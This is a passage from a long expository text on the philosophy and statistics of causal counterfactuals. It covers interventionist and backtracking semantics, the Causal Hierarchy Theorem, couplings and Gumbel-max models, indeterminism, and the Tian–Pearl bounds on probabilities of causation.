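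Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extends the structural approach to such claims by considering every way of making the antecedent true:

| Intervention | Prisoner |
|---|---|
| A does not shoot | Dies |
| B does not shoot | Dies |
| Neither shoots | Lives |

On Briggs's rule, the claim is true only if the prisoner dies in all three rows, so it is false. Lewis's logic, unlike Briggs's, lets us infer "if A or B, then C" from "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". Briggs's logic, unlike Lewis's, lets us infer "if A, then C" from "if A or B, then C". Rosella and Sprenger (2022) use the same three kinds of submodel to give such claims a probability in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*.

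Briggs's rule requires giving up the substitution of logical equivalents in antecedents. "I struck the match" is logically equivalent to "I struck it with oxygen in the room or I struck it without". If we could substitute one for the other, the rule would let us infer from "if I had struck the match, it would have lit" that it would have lit without oxygen. Some evidence from ordinary language supports giving up substitution. Lassiter reports in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* that Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion showed that "not A or not B" and "not both A and B" behave differently in antecedents, although they are equivalent in classical logic.

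Briggs also found that modus ponens, the inference from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", can fail when Q is itself a counterfactual. In the firing squad, the claim "if A had shot, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died" is true. We first set A to 1, which deletes A's dependence on the captain, so when we then set the captain's signal to 0, A still shoots and the prisoner dies. A also did shoot. Yet "if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died" is false, because in the original model A shoots only on the signal.

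This happens because setting a variable to the value it already has changes the mechanisms but not the facts. Modus ponens corresponds to weak centering, the assumption that no world is closer to ours than our own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, most theorists accept modus ponens for simple counterfactuals, and Briggs's logic preserves it for them. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* explores giving up the nearness interpretation, while Fisher (2017) replies to the counterexample in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*.

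### Changing the background instead of a mechanism

The objection that rifleman A always obeys is an example of backtracking. In a backtracking counterfactual, we leave all the mechanisms intact and explain the antecedent by different background conditions. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, use the firing squad to compare it with the interventional reading:

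| World | Court orders | Captain signals | A shoots | B shoots | Prisoner dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intervention on A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Backtracking | No | No | No | No | No |

The philosophical argument for backtracking starts from a dilemma. If the laws and the initial conditions determine everything that happens, an event could have been different only if the laws had been broken or the initial conditions had been different. Lewis chose a small violation of the laws, which he called a miracle, and Pearl's interventions are a more orderly version of that choice. Cian Dorr, Barry Loewer and Michael Esfeld prefer to keep the laws and change the initial conditions.

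Closest-world semantics is compatible with either choice. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows this with an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw has the same background as the actual one, Suzy still throws and the bottle breaks. But we can also rank worlds so that the closest one has a different background, in which neither of them throws and the bottle survives.

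Ordinary speakers seem to use both readings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and others, in which people backtracked more often when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event and mostly did not when asked about its effects. Other studies found that whether people backtrack also depends on the wording of the question and on how deterministic the mechanism is. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that historians backtrack too, because when they imagine a different decision, they look for conditions that could plausibly have led to it.

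James Woodward, a leading interventionist, replies that the two kinds of counterfactual have different truth conditions and suit different questions. Backtracking is appropriate for working out how the past would have had to differ, as in a diagnosis, and intervention for working out whether one thing causes another. This seems right for the firing squad. "If A hadn't shot, there would have been no order" is a reasonable inference about an obedient rifleman, but it doesn't show that his shot caused the order. Algorithmic decisions raise the same choice. An applicant told that $5,000 more income would have secured her a loan may try to earn it, so the prediction should include the effect of higher income on her savings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think backtracking is a promising alternative if she only wants to understand the refusal.

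To calculate a backtracking counterfactual, we need to know which changes to the background are more plausible. Von Kügelgen and colleagues represent this by a probability distribution P_B(u* | u), the backtracking conditional, where u is the actual background and u* the imagined one. Multiplying it by P(u) gives a joint distribution over pairs of backgrounds. We condition this distribution on the actual evidence and the antecedent, then solve the unchanged functions using u*.

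Their numerical example has the functions X ← U_X, Y ← X + U_Y and Z ← X + Y + U_Z. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values are 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? If we intervene on Y, X stays at 1 and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If we backtrack, X and U_Y must add up to 3, and there are infinitely many ways to achieve this:

| Explanation for Y = 3 | X | U_Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
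| Change only U_Y | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Change only U_X | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Change both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If the changes are normally distributed, the expected value of Z is 3 + r/(1 + r), where r is the variance the modeller allows for U_X divided by the variance allowed for U_Y. The data do not determine r, so the answer can be anywhere between 3 and 4.

Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed a simpler conditional in 2015 to model how people reason. Each background variable keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise takes a fresh value from its usual distribution. Suppose s is 0.8 and a neighbour's hose runs on one day in ten. If it ran today, the probability that it also runs on the imagined day is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, before we take the antecedent into account. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because it can't keep a variable close to its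 actual value without keeping it exactly the same.

Backtracking has two further limits. First, some antecedents have no solution. In the firing squad, for example, no setting of the background variables makes A shoot and B hold his fire. Fisher has proposed backtracking where possible and intervening only where necessary. Second, backtracking counterfactuals cannot show the direction of causation. If X always equals Y, these counterfactuals are the same whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or a background factor determines both.

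### Worlds that share any amount of information

Backtracking lets the background differ between worlds, but still starts from a causal model. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) start instead from pairs of worlds. Each point in their space is a pair from the product Ω^F × Ω^CF, where Ω^F is the set of possible outcomes in the factual world and Ω^CF is the set in the counterfactual world. A probability distribution over the pairs gives the probability of each outcome in each world and describes how the two worlds are related. They call this a counterfactual probability space, and it doesn't involve interventions.

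The worlds can be independent, like two tosses of a fair coin, or synchronized, so that each completely determines the other. Most cases are in between. In one of their examples, two astronomical observations use the same telescope, but the weather can differ. If the sky is clear in both worlds, the astronomer sees the star in both or in neither, depending on whether the telescope works. If it is overcast in either world, the results can differ.

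Park and colleagues represent interventions with additional probability distributions, called causal kernels. Each kernel gives the joint distribution over both worlds after someone sets particular variables. A variable must take the value someone gives it, and an intervention in one world cannot change the probabilities of events in the other.

Their main example is a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. Students like this make up 0.17 of the total probability, which divides as follows:

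| In the counterfactual world | Attends, passes | Attends, fails | Absent, passes | Absent, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Someone makes the student attend | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

If we had *observed* the student attending, we condition on the first two columns of the first row, and the probability of passing is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. If someone had *forced* the student to attend, we use the second row, and the probability is 0.04/0.17, or about 0.24. If we let the student choose again, the probability is 0.03/0.17, or about 0.18.

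In this framework, setting a variable to its actual value can also make a difference, which consistency rules out in a structural model. For a student who attended and passed, the probability of passing again in a counterfactual world without intervention is about 0.88, since the student might not attend this time. Forcing the student to attend raises it to about 0.91.

Park and colleagues conclude that Pearl's hierarchy, which places counterfactuals above interventions, is misleading. They regard the two as independent additions to ordinary probability. Part of this disagreement is about words, because Pearl's counterfactuals concern worlds that differ by interventions, while Park and colleagues use the term more broadly. But they are right that someone could know the joint distribution of two worlds without knowing the effect of any action. When X always equals Y, for example, the backtracking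 counterfactuals are compatible with three different causal structures. Pearl's ordering still holds for counterfactuals that come from a structural model and involve interventions.

Park and colleagues show how to construct a counterfactual space from any structural causal model, backtracking model or potential-outcomes model. Their framework also covers feedback, processes in continuous time, and systems whose variables affect the background. However, the modeller has to supply much more than in a structural model. The student example has two variables in each of its two worlds, so there are 16 possible sets of variables to intervene on, including the empty set, and each needs its own kernel. In a structural model, the functions and P(U) determine all 16 kernels. The general framework also has no rule for how much the worlds should share. Park and colleagues expect structural models to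 remain useful as a compact way to specify a space.

### Antecedents with no clear intervention

We can always change a function on paper, but it may be unclear what the change would be in practice. Suppose an employer rejects a woman, and we ask whether she would have got the job if she had been a man. The employer gives each applicant one point per year of experience, adds a point if the applicant has a man's name, and hires anyone who scores at least 6. She has four years of experience, but would have had six if she had been male from birth, because other employers also favour men. Changing only the name on her application gives a score of 4 + 1 = 5, so she still doesn't get the job, while changing her sex from birth gives 6 + 1 = 7, so she does.

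"If she had been a man" could mean either change, and do(sex = male) does not specify which. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* warns that using one symbol for both an operation on a model and an action in the world can hide this kind of problem. Paul Holland, and separately Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, have disputed whether attributes such as race and sex are valid causes. A researcher can avoid the difficulty by studying a narrower variable that someone could change, such as the name on an application. But the answer then concerns the employer's response to a name and leaves out the two years of experience she lost earlier.

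Backtracking would not remove the ambiguity, although von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest it might help here because it requires no intervention. If sex has no causes in the model other than its own background factor, and we keep the other background factors fixed, changing that factor has the same consequences as intervening on sex. The two readings differ only if other background factors change too. A person with a different national origin might have had different parents, a different first language and a different education. The modeller would have to decide which of these to change, and after enough changes it becomes doubtful whether the question is still about the same person.

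The answer can also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose we add a variable J to the firing squad model, with J = 1 if A's rifle jams, so that A shoots only if the captain signals and J = 0. The interventional answer is still that the prisoner would have died if A had not shot. But the backtracking answer is no longer certain, because the absence of a court order is no longer the only possible explanation for A not shooting. His rifle might have jammed, in which case B would have shot and the prisoner would have died.

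Even the claim that one variable has no effect on another may depend on the choice of variables. Park and colleagues give an example with three variables, each equal to 0 or 1, in which the third is 0 with probability 1/2. Setting the first to 0 leaves this probability unchanged. Setting the second to 0 lowers it to 1/4, and setting both to 0 lowers it to 1/8. The first variable therefore affects the third, but only in combination with the second. If the modeller leaves out the second variable, the first appears to have no effect on the third.

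## Why experiments leave counterfactuals open

Even if we agree to keep the background fixed and change only one mechanism, we may be unable to say what would have happened to a particular patient. Bareinboim and colleagues demonstrate this with two models of a medical treatment, X, and recovery, Y. In both models, X and a background factor U are independent tosses of a fair coin, but the functions for recovery differ:

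- First model: Y ← U.
- Second model: Y ← 1 if X = U, and 0 otherwise.

| U | First model, untreated | First model, treated | Second model, untreated | Second model, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dies | Dies | Recovers | Dies |
| 1 | Recovers | Recovers | Dies | Recovers |

In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. A randomized trial would give the same result, because X is already randomized. Yet the treatment affects nobody in the first model, while in the second it saves half of the patients and kills the other half.

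A patient who was treated and died must have had U = 0 in both models. Without the treatment, she would have died in the first model and recovered in the second, so P(Y_{X=0} = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0) is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. We cannot determine which model is right from any experiment on X and Y.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the problem with these two models is typical. They say that the counterfactual layer *collapses* to the interventional layer for a given model if every model with the same endogenous variables and interventional probabilities also has the same counterfactual probabilities. They define the collapse of the interventional layer to the associational layer in the same way. According to their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the models for which any layer collapses form a set of measure zero. There can be many such models, but a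 model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them.

When the treatment and the outcome each have two values, the counterfactual probabilities depend on the shares of eight types of patient, one for each combination of actual treatment, response without treatment and response with it. The shares add up to 1, so seven of them can vary freely. Records of who was treated and who recovered provide three independent numbers, and a trial adds two more, the recovery rates with and without treatment. The two numbers still unknown describe how often the two responses go together, one among treated patients and the other among untreated patients. The data determine both numbers only if, within each group, at least one of the two responses is the same for every patient. Models that meet this condition lie on the edge of the seven-dimensional space of possible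 shares.

The general proof has two parts. The first shows that the interventional layer never collapses to the associational one. If some variables in a model depend on each other, a single background factor could produce the same observations without any variable affecting another. If they are all independent, we can add an effect that does not show up in the observations. Suppose U_1 and U_2 are fair coins, and patients are treated exactly when the coins match. A patient recovers if U_1 = 1, or if she is treated while U_1 = 0 and U_2 = 1. The second condition never occurs without intervention, because patients whose coins differ go untreated. The records look just like those of the first two models, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

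The second part shows that the counterfactual layer almost never collapses to the interventional one. We find two background settings with different potential responses and swap those responses with a small probability. In the first coin model, half of the treated patients would die with or without treatment, and the other half would recover either way. If we take a few patients from each half and exchange their responses to going untreated, their actual outcomes stay the same, and so does the number who would recover untreated, so neither the records nor a trial would reveal the change. But some of the patients who died would now have recovered without treatment. Swapping every patient's response to the option she did not receive turns the first model into the second.

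Bareinboim and colleagues do the same with their drug model, in which hypertension affects treatment and treatment affects survival. They remove 0.5% of the population from patients who would survive only with hypertension and another 0.5% from those who would survive only without it. They replace these patients with 0.5% who would survive either way and 0.5% who would die either way. The proportion who would survive either way rises from 17.5% to 18%, but all observational and interventional probabilities stay the same.

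Experiments do settle some counterfactuals. If U is a fair coin, X ← U and Y ← X, then an experiment shows that Y always equals the value we give X. Every unit must respond this way, so there are no differing responses to swap between units. The sprinkler that always turns the grass green is also an exception, because a response that is certain when the sprinkler is on can be paired with the response when it is off in only one way. A smooth distribution over models gives no weight to mechanisms with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, but people often build such mechanisms, as in locks and logic circuits. "Almost never" is therefore a claim about the space of possible models, and it doesn't describe how rare exceptions are among the systems we are likely to meet.

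The theorem also allows some counterfactuals to be identifiable. In the drug example, a trial would show that 40% of patients survive if nobody gets the drug. The records show that 22.7% of the population went untreated and survived, so the other 17.3% must be treated patients who would have survived without the drug. Treated patients make up 29% of the population, so about 60% of them would have survived untreated. This figure describes what would have happened without the drug to patients who actually took it, yet we can calculate it from records and a trial. A trial would still not give us the 2.17% for untreated patients who died, because that figure depends on how the same patient would respond both with and without the drug.

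Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem does not rule out causal inference in general. The causal graph can often make up for a missing experiment, and researchers can sometimes recover part of the graph from observations by assuming that the variables have no independences except those the graph implies. But they need some assumption of this kind, because more data of the same type or a faster computer would not help.

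### How much chance the two worlds share

Experiments leave counterfactuals open because they give the distribution of outcomes in each world separately, while a counterfactual depends on how the outcomes are paired across worlds. A coupling is a joint distribution that pairs them without changing the distribution in either world.

Suppose a trial finds that patients recover with probability 0.6 if untreated and 0.8 if treated. An untreated patient failed to recover. Would she have recovered with treatment? Here are three possible couplings:

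- *One shared threshold.* Each patient has a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that measures how hard she is to cure. She recovers untreated if U is below 0.6 and treated if U is below 0.8. Our patient's U is above 0.6, and half of that range is below 0.8, so the answer is 0.5.
- *Independent chances.* Her recovery depends on one random number if she is untreated and on a separate one if she is treated. Her failure to recover tells us nothing about the second number, so the answer is 0.8.
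- *Opposite extremes.* She recovers untreated if U is below 0.6 and treated if U is above 0.2. Everyone who fails to recover untreated has a U above 0.6 and would have recovered with treatment, so the answer is 1.

| Share of patients who recover | Shared threshold | Independent | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without treatment | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Only with treatment | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
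| Only without treatment | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| In neither case | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |

In each column, the first two rows add up to 0.8, and the first and third rows add up to 0.6. The average effect of treatment is 0.2 in all three columns, but the share of patients whose recovery treatment prevents ranges from 0 to 0.2. Mixtures of these couplings can produce any answer between 0.5 and 1 for our patient.

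Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, use this distinction to classify causal questions. A question belongs to the interventional layer if its answer depends only on the separate distributions of the potential outcomes, and to the counterfactual layer if it also depends on how those outcomes are paired. For example, a trial can show how much a treatment changes the median outcome, but not the median of the changes in individual patients. They classify the average effect among treated patients as interventional, although Pearl's notation for it combines an actual treatment with an imagined outcome. They note that researchers who disagree about a quantity's layer can still agree on whether it is identifiable.

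Researchers use several assumptions to fill the gap. Monotonicity means that the treatment never prevents a recovery, which selects the first column of our table. Rank preservation means that patients keep the same places in the order from worst to best outcome, with or without treatment. Researchers can also assume a particular copula, which is a formula for the dependence between two variables that leaves their separate distributions unchanged. Medical knowledge may favour one of these assumptions. Monotonicity is plausible if a drug only strengthens the body's own recovery, but not if some patients are allergic to it. The recovery rates of 0.6 and 0.8 are compatible with both cases.

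### Three outcomes and the Gumbel-max model

With more than two outcomes, even a shared threshold leaves a choice open, because we have to decide the order of the outcomes along the scale. Suppose a trial gives the following probabilities:

| | Recovers | Stays ill | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Treated | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose an untreated patient stayed ill. If we order the outcomes as recovery, illness and death, her U is between 0.3 and 0.8. Treated patients recover if U is below 0.6 and stay ill if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, so with treatment she would have recovered with probability 0.6 and could not have died. If we order the outcomes as illness, death and recovery, her U is below 0.5. Treated patients then stay ill if U is below 0.3, die if it is between 0.3 and 0.4, and recover if it is higher, so with treatment she would have died with probability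 0.2, even though treatment halves the overall risk of death.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, propose a condition that rules out results like this, which they call counterfactual stability. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i under the actual treatment and p′_i its probability under the alternative. If i is the actual outcome, then a different outcome j is possible under the alternative only if

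p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i.

The probability of j must be multiplied by a larger factor than the probability of i. In our example, treatment multiplies the probability of recovery by 2, of illness by 0.6 and of death by 0.5. A patient who stayed ill untreated might therefore have recovered with treatment but would not have died.

To satisfy the condition, Oberst and Sontag use the Gumbel-max trick, a standard method for drawing random outcomes. Each outcome j has probability p_j and gets its own random score, g_j = −log(−log u_j), where u_j is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The outcome with the largest total, log p_j + g_j, is the one that occurs. Suppose a patient's scores are 0.2 for recovery, 0.4 for illness and 0.5 for death. Without treatment, the totals are −1.00, −0.29 and −1.11, so she stays ill. Treatment changes the probabilities but not the scores, so the totals become −0.31, −0.80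 and −1.80, and she recovers.

In practice, we see the outcome but not the scores. One way to infer them is to draw many sets of scores at random, discard those that would not have produced the actual outcome, and use the rest with the new probabilities. Because the scores stay fixed, another outcome can overtake the actual one only if its log probability rises by more, which is the condition for stability. For a patient who stayed ill untreated, the exact results are:

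| Coupling | Recovers if treated | Stays ill | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: recovery, illness, death | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Threshold: illness, death, recovery | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Independent chances | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0 |

All four couplings are consistent with the trial. Across all possible couplings, the probability that she would have recovered ranges from 0.2 to 1. Requiring counterfactual stability narrows the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, and Gumbel-max gives 0.41. With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity and allows only one value, so Gumbel-max gives 0.5 in the earlier example, as the shared threshold does.

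Stability is a reasonable condition, but a mechanism that violates it can fit the data equally well. For example, a treatment might kill a few allergic patients who would otherwise only have stayed ill, while saving a larger number who would have died. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish Gumbel-max from other mechanisms with the same probabilities. In 2019 they knew of no other model that satisfied stability and could represent every discrete distribution, but they had not proved that none existed.

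They tested the method on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A computer had learned a treatment policy from 1,000 patient histories that left out blood glucose and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods suggested that the learned policy was better than the one the simulated doctors had used, although it was much worse. The counterfactual method overestimated the policy just as much on average, but it also identified the patients whose outcomes would supposedly have changed. About 10% of all the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the learned policy. The history of one such patient showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while her glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactual was wrong, but examining it revealed the error in the learned policy.

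In *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi and Paoletti (2022) apply Gumbel-max to systems that move step by step between states, such as a robot crossing a grid. Their method can estimate whether the robot would have reached its goal if its control policy had changed five steps earlier. They avoid the threshold approach because its answers depend heavily on the order in which the states are listed. They also point out that many sets of scores can produce the same observed step, so the method can usually give only a probability for the counterfactual outcome. This uncertainty would remain even if we knew that Gumbel-max was the true mechanism, and not knowing the mechanism adds to it.

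### Separating the tested part from the chosen part

You cannot tell from the functions in a structural model which features come from data and which are choices. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) illustrates this with a fictitious trial in which patients receive a random dose, t, between 0 and 10. Health scores at each dose are normally distributed with mean m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14) and variance 1. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, well below the average of 7.8 for that dose. What would she have scored at a dose of 6, where the average is 9.7?

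The model is often written as Y ← m(T) + U, where U is random noise. Besides describing the data, this equation implies that Alice has the same noise at every dose. She therefore keeps her rank among the patients, and would have scored 6.9 at a dose of 6. De Lara gives another function with the same distribution at every dose, in which the noise changes sign when the dose passes 5. With that function, Alice would have scored 12.6 at a dose of 6, moving from far below average to far above it.

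Someone who wanted to change only the counterfactual assumption might not know which part of the function to alter. Multiplying m(t) by a constant, for example, changes the predictions for the trial but still preserves the patients' ranks. De Lara therefore specifies the two parts separately, in three steps:

1. For each dose, find the increasing function ψ(e | t) that turns a standard normal variable into the distribution of outcomes at that dose. In this trial, ψ(e | t) = m(t) + e. Data from the trial can test this part.
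2. Choose how a patient's outcomes at different doses are related. We do this by choosing a family of variables, E_t, with one for each dose. Each has a standard normal distribution, but they can be correlated with one another in many ways. Data from the trial cannot test this part.
3. Combine them as Y_t = ψ(E_t | t).

| Choice of E_t | Alice's score at a dose of 6 |
|---|---|
| The same at every dose | 6.9 |
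| Changes sign when the dose passes 5 | 12.6 |
| More similar for closer doses, with a correlation of 0.61 between 4 and 6 | 8.0 on average |
| Independent for every dose | 9.7 on average |

De Lara calls such a model a canonical representation. It puts a probability distribution on the functions from dose to outcome instead of on an abstract noise variable. Alice's function is one of these. In 1994 Balke and Pearl used a similar construction to calculate bounds. De Lara extends it to any Markovian model, proves that canonical representations can express the same counterfactuals as structural models, and uses them to specify counterfactual assumptions. This makes the assumptions easier to see and change but gives no new evidence about which assumption is right.

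People who agree that patients should keep their ranks may still disagree when the outcome has several dimensions. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) illustrates rank preservation with grades at two equivalent universities. If the grades differ only because of the universities' environments, it makes sense to match a student in the top 5% at one with a student in the top 5% at the other. But if the outcome is both blood pressure and weight, there is no single order from lowest to highest. The paper compares three ways to extend rank preservation to such cases: minimizing the total squared distance between matched outcomes, preserving ranks under a multidimensional definition, and matching one variable at a time. All three give the same result for a single variable but can differ for two or more. Researchers often choose the first because it is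 mathematically convenient, but that is not evidence that patients respond that way.

We can calculate the lowest and highest answers that any coupling allows instead of choosing one coupling. Wu and Wang include this approach, called partial identification, among their responses to the gap. For one treatment and one outcome, each patient has a response type, which is a function from treatments to outcomes. We list all the types, require their shares to match the data, and find the smallest and largest possible values of the counterfactual probability. This gives the range from 0.5 to 1 in the two-outcome example and from 0.2 to 1 in the three-outcome example. In the next section, we derive such bounds for the probability that one event was needed for another.

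The results can be precise without settling the answer. In the earlier drug example, a trial together with records of treatment and survival would show that at most 7.2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. However, the number of response types grows quickly with the number of causes. A binary outcome with five binary causes has 2^32 types, or more than four billion. The bounds also widen when we know less about the graph or suspect hidden common causes.

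### Irreducible randomness

So far, we have assumed that a patient has a definite response to each treatment, even if nobody can know both. But some mechanisms may be random even when described in full detail. If nothing determines how a patient would have responded, it seems wrong to treat the unknown response as a hidden fact about her. The statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2000 that such counterfactuals rest on metaphysical assumptions that data cannot support.

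Pearl replies that we can always move the randomness into the exogenous variables. Beckers (2025) explains in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* how this works for a two-valued treatment and a two-valued outcome. We add a variable U_Y with four possible values, one for each way a patient could respond: recovering only with treatment, recovering only without it, always recovering or never recovering. The treatment and U_Y together determine the outcome. We can choose the probabilities of the four values so that the new model gives the same probabilities as the original for every observation and intervention.

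Moving the randomness into U is always possible mathematically, but usually in more than one way. If recovery has probability 0.6 without treatment and 0.8 with it, each column of our earlier table is a valid choice of probabilities for U_Y. Choosing one adds a coupling that the original model did not contain. Pearl assumes that one of the choices is true, so the answer for our patient is a fact that we may be unable to discover. Someone who thinks recovery is irreducibly random could accept the calculation but deny that there is any such fact.

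Beckers argues that U_Y sometimes cannot stand for anything real, even if the world is deterministic. We can illustrate this with a machine whose complete state is the position of a dial. Position 1 produces a red light, position 2 a green one and position 3 a blue one. A model that records only whether the dial is at 1 treats the light as randomly green or blue when it isn't. To make the model deterministic, we could add an exogenous variable W that decides between green and blue. But exogenous variables in a Markovian model are independent, so W must also be able to take either value when the dial is at 1. Those two values would have to describe two different states of the machine, but there is only one state with the dial at 1.

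We could avoid this problem by recording the exact position of the dial. Beckers objects that the only general rule for choosing the right variables is to keep looking until the model becomes deterministic. In the social sciences, a suitable finer description may not exist, because nobody has decided exactly how a term like "inflation" or "civil war" corresponds to microscopic events. He assumes that at least some systems have a most detailed level of description, and acknowledges that someone could deny this. If we accept the assumption, his argument shows that determinism at the most detailed level doesn't guarantee a realistic deterministic model at the level we care about. It does not show that U_Y gives wrong predictions for experiments.

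Unlike Dawid, Beckers thinks that counterfactuals can still have probabilities when no realistic deterministic model exists. He calls a model causally complete if it includes every cause of each variable, directly or through the variables in the model. Once we know the values of all these causes, nothing else could link a patient's outcome in one world to her outcome in another, so Beckers treats her potential outcomes as independent. If our model of the 0.6 and 0.8 recovery rates were complete, the untreated patient who failed to recover would have recovered with probability 0.8 if treated. Beckers proves that this approach is equivalent to one that Galhotra and Halpern published in 2024.

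An earlier proposal, *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024), replaces the usual functions with ones that can return several values. For example, an untreated patient's function might allow both recovery and death. If a mechanism has the same inputs in an imagined world as in the actual one, it must produce the same result, even if other results were possible. In the earlier $10,000 bet, the coin would therefore still have landed tails if you had called tails. This assumes that your call did not affect the toss, but not that anything determined it. The treated patient is a harder case. Without the treatment, the mechanism would have had a different input, so the actual outcome doesn't settle what it would have produced.

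*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* defines counterfactuals differently from Beckers and criticizes his definition as a guide to policy. It claims that policymakers who used his definition would conclude that tossing a coin is a good way to decide future relations between Switzerland and Luxembourg. This is a good reason not to use such counterfactuals as forecasts, since a coin that landed well once may not do so again. The objection is weaker for questions about a past toss, where we want to keep the actual result fixed.

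The main practical difficulty with Beckers's approach is knowing whether a model is complete. In the party example, if Ann's attendance is the only cause of Bob's, the independent coupling correctly gives a probability of 0.9 that he would have joined her tonight. But if his occasional anger explains the exceptions, the model has left out a cause, and the right answer is 1. Attendance records would be the same in both cases. Beckers accepts that his approach is useful only where we can establish completeness, and suggests that the best candidates are systems people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

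## The probability that one event was needed for another

A court deciding whether a drug killed a patient rarely knows enough about the drug to say how her outcomes with and without it are related, but it may not need to. The usual standard in civil cases is "more likely than not", so it would be enough to know that the probability is between 0.6 and 0.9. A randomized trial, combined with records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, can sometimes give such a range without any assumption about how the two outcomes are related.

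### Necessity and sufficiency

In 1999 Pearl defined three probabilities of causation. For a drug that may be fatal, let X = 1 if a patient takes it and Y = 1 if the patient dies.

| Quantity | Question | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity (PN) | A patient took the drug and died. Would she have lived without it? | P(Y_{X=0} = 0 \| X = 1, Y = 1) |
| Probability of sufficiency (PS) | A patient went without the drug and lived. Would she have died if she had taken it? | P(Y_{X=1} = 1 \| X = 0, Y = 0) |
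| Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) | Would a patient die with the drug and live without it? | P(Y_{X=1} = 1, Y_{X=0} = 0) |

PN and PS can differ widely. Oxygen has a PN close to 1 for house fires, but its PS is close to 0 because most rooms full of oxygen never burn. A low PN doesn't clear someone of blame. In the firing squad, rifleman A's shot has a PN of 0 because B would have killed the prisoner anyway, but this doesn't determine whether A's shot was an actual cause of the death.

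The three quantities are linked. Suppose a patient would die with the drug and live without it. By consistency, she died if she took it and lived if she didn't, so she belongs to one of the two groups in the definitions of PN and PS. Therefore

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) · PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) · PS.

PNS is therefore at most P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0), a limit that *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) includes in its comparison of bounding methods. We can calculate this limit from records alone, but PN and PS could still be anything from 0 to 1.

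### Combining a trial with records

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, show what a trial adds, using an imaginary lawsuit. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died, and the manufacturer is accused of causing his death. The court has these figures:

| | Trial, drug | Trial, no drug | Own choice, drug | Own choice, no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
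| Deaths per 1,000 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer relies on the trial, in which the excess risk is only (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5%, of the risk with the drug. The plaintiff replies that the trial describes patients in general, while Mr. A chose the drug himself and died. The records hardly seem to help the plaintiff, because people who chose the drug died much less often than people who didn't.

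Yet the two sets of figures together imply that the drug killed Mr. A. Half the population chose the drug, so among 2,000 people, 1,000 used it and 1,000 did not. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 people would die without the drug, so 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these deaths. No user would therefore have died without the drug, so it must have killed both users who died, and PN is 1.

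The general derivation starts with the same subtraction. The share of the population who took the drug but would have died without it is

k = P(Y_{X=0} = 1) − P(X = 0, Y = 1).

Some of these people may be users who died, and others may be users whom the drug saved. PN is lowest if as many of them as possible are among the dead, and highest if as many as possible are among the survivors. In the first case, PN is 1 − k/P(X = 1, Y = 1), or 0 if that is negative. Rearranging both cases gives the Tian–Pearl bounds:

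- Lower bound: [P(Y = 1) − P(Y_{X=0} = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1), or 0 if this is negative.
- Upper bound: [P(Y_{X=0} = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1), or 1 if this is greater than 1.

For Mr. A, the lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. Tian and Pearl obtained the bounds by applying linear programming, a standard optimization method, to the shares of the eight patient types. The bounds are sharp, which means that narrowing them requires more data or assumptions.

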